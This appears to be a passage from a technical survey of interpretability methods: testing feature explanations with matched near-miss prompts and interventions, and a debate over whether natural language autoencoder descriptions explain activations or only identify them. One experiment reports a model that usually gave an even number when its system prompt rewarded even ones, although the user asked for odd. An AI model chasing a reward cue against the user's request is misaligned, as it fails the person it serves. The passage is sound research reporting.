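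Output descriptions can also help with input tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for features that Neuronpedia lists as never firing. The prompts activated 62% of such features in the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those in its feed-forward layers. A tester looking for inputs that an explanation omits could try tokens from the feature's output description.

### Using members and near-misses as matched pairs

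A grammar can supply the inputs for an interchange intervention, because a member and its near-miss differ in one known respect. Take the "p.m." feature again, and suppose that the model reliably continues these texts as shown:

- "The match starts at 7 p.m., in the" → "evening"
- "The match starts at 7 a.m., in the" → "morning"

The tester records the feature's activation at "p.m." in one run and copies it to "a.m." in the other. If the model uses the feature to tell evening from morning, "evening" should become more likely in the "a.m." run. Copying the low value from "a.m." to "p.m." tests whether the model needs the feature. If the sentences also differed in their hour and subject, the tester would find it harder to tell which difference the feature represented.

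With an SAE, the tester should change only the chosen feature. To change its activation from *f* to *f*′, the tester adds (*f*′ − *f*)·*d* to the model's activations, where *d* is the feature's direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that replacing the activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect would combine both changes.

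The result need not be all or nothing. Let *D* be the log-probability of "evening" minus that of "morning". The share of the difference that the feature carries is then

(*D* after copying − *D* for the near-miss) / (*D* for the member − *D* for the near-miss).

In an invented example, if the member's value is 3, the near-miss's is −3, and copying raises the near-miss's value to −1.5, the share is 1.5/6, or 25%. Repeating the copying with random features would show how much of that 25% any change of similar size would cause.

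Overclaims provide some causal evidence without any intervention. In the invented test, the feature did not fire on "10:00 p.m." If the model still continues that text with "evening", the feature isn't necessary for that prediction.

No published study seems to have used near-misses generated from an explanation's grammar in this way, though several come close. The 2023 test of GPT-2 XL filled templates with strings that fit the explanation and others that didn't, such as "college" in place of a year. Menon and colleagues combined grammar-generated text with interventions, but their grammars defined the language the models learned, not the explanation of a feature. Researchers also use matched prompts to study what parts of a model do, but they take the pairs from tasks, not from explanations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that gives every input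 a fixed counterpart for interventions, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of".

### Can a description identify an activation without explaining it?

A newer method describes a model's whole state at one token instead of a single feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. One model turns an activation vector *h* into a few short paragraphs of English, and the other turns the English back into a vector *ĥ*. Training minimises the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

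Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Suppose a state is described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The claim about the words may be enough to identify the vector. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that leads to a similar vector, would leave the reconstruction just as good. An intervention could distinguish the claims, because they predict different changes in what the model writes.

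Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar system were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better than that system did.

The best reply is that changing the meaning of a description can change the model's behaviour in the expected way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that it normally ends with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, but the edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have promoted that word. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded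 even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers more common than a random vector did, although the edit didn't ask for odd numbers.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection, but object that a belief about rewards, a stored instruction and a tendency towards certain answers could all respond to the edit in the same way. They also point out that the evidence comes from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score.

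The reply therefore supports some of the descriptions, but it doesn't show that reconstruction tests whether they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree, since they recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and checking these by other methods. They found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy and covered only claims about the input text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges each claim separately and compares the original reconstructor with an independently trained one.

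As a low-effort check, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim about what the state does and seeing whether the reconstructed vector changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they suggest steering the model with the difference between the two vectors to see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They would also report claims that identify a state separately from claims about its purpose, and mark claims about purpose as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. The same division would suit feature explanations, where "fires on times followed by *p.m.*" and "tells the model that it is evening" need different tests.
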